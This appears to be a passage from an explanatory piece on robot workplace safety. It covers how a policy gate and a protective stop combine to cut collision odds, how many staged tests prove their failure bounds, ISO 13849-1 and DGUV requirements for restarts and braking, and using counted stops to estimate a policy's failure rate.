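| 4% | 10% | 1 in 250,000 |
| 4% | 1% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100% (no gate) | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |

A mediocre gate and a good stop together do far better than either alone, and their separate contributions are much easier to prove than their combined effect. Showing that the gate misses at most 4% of dangers takes about 75 dangerous cases without a miss. Showing that the stop fails in at most 1% of dangerous cases takes about 300 without a failure. Engineers can stage all these cases with a dummy in a few weeks, instead of waiting 300 days for a clean record. They also need to know how common dangerous tasks are, which they can estimate from the robot's ordinary work.

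Shared blind spots weaken this combination just as they weaken a combination of gates. If the scanner cannot detect half of the dangers that the gate misses, u is 50% for those dangers, and the chance of a collision is one in 50,000 instead of one in 2.5 million. Separate sensors in different positions reduce this problem. ISO 13849-1 addresses a similar problem within the safety controls, where dirt, heat or a short circuit could disable two channels at once. DGUV explains that designs that rely on self-tests or duplicate channels must score at least 65 out of 100 points on a list of countermeasures.

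A stop must also leave people safe afterwards. The standard requires designers to specify what triggers each safety function, and how and how quickly the machine must react. According to DGUV, they must also specify how the machine behaves when it loses power and under what conditions it may restart. An arm that holds a drum over somebody's head needs a mechanical brake, because cutting the motor's power would let the arm fall. A strict restart condition is meant to prevent what happened with the Cruise robotaxi, which stopped after its collision but started again about a twentieth of a second later.

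Too many stops create a risk, because workers who keep losing time when a scanner stops the robot may disable the scanner. The 2023 edition therefore requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat safety functions. A better policy reduces that motivation because it triggers fewer stops.

The workshop can also use protective stops to test the policy without waiting for injuries. If it counts every stop that the policy caused as a failure, 30 stops in 300,000 tasks give the policy's own failure rate as about one in 10,000, with a 95% upper bound of about one in 7,400. The record that the EU's Regulation will require of safety software could supply part of this count. That record will not include dangers that the scanner did not detect, so the workshop also needs people to report near misses.
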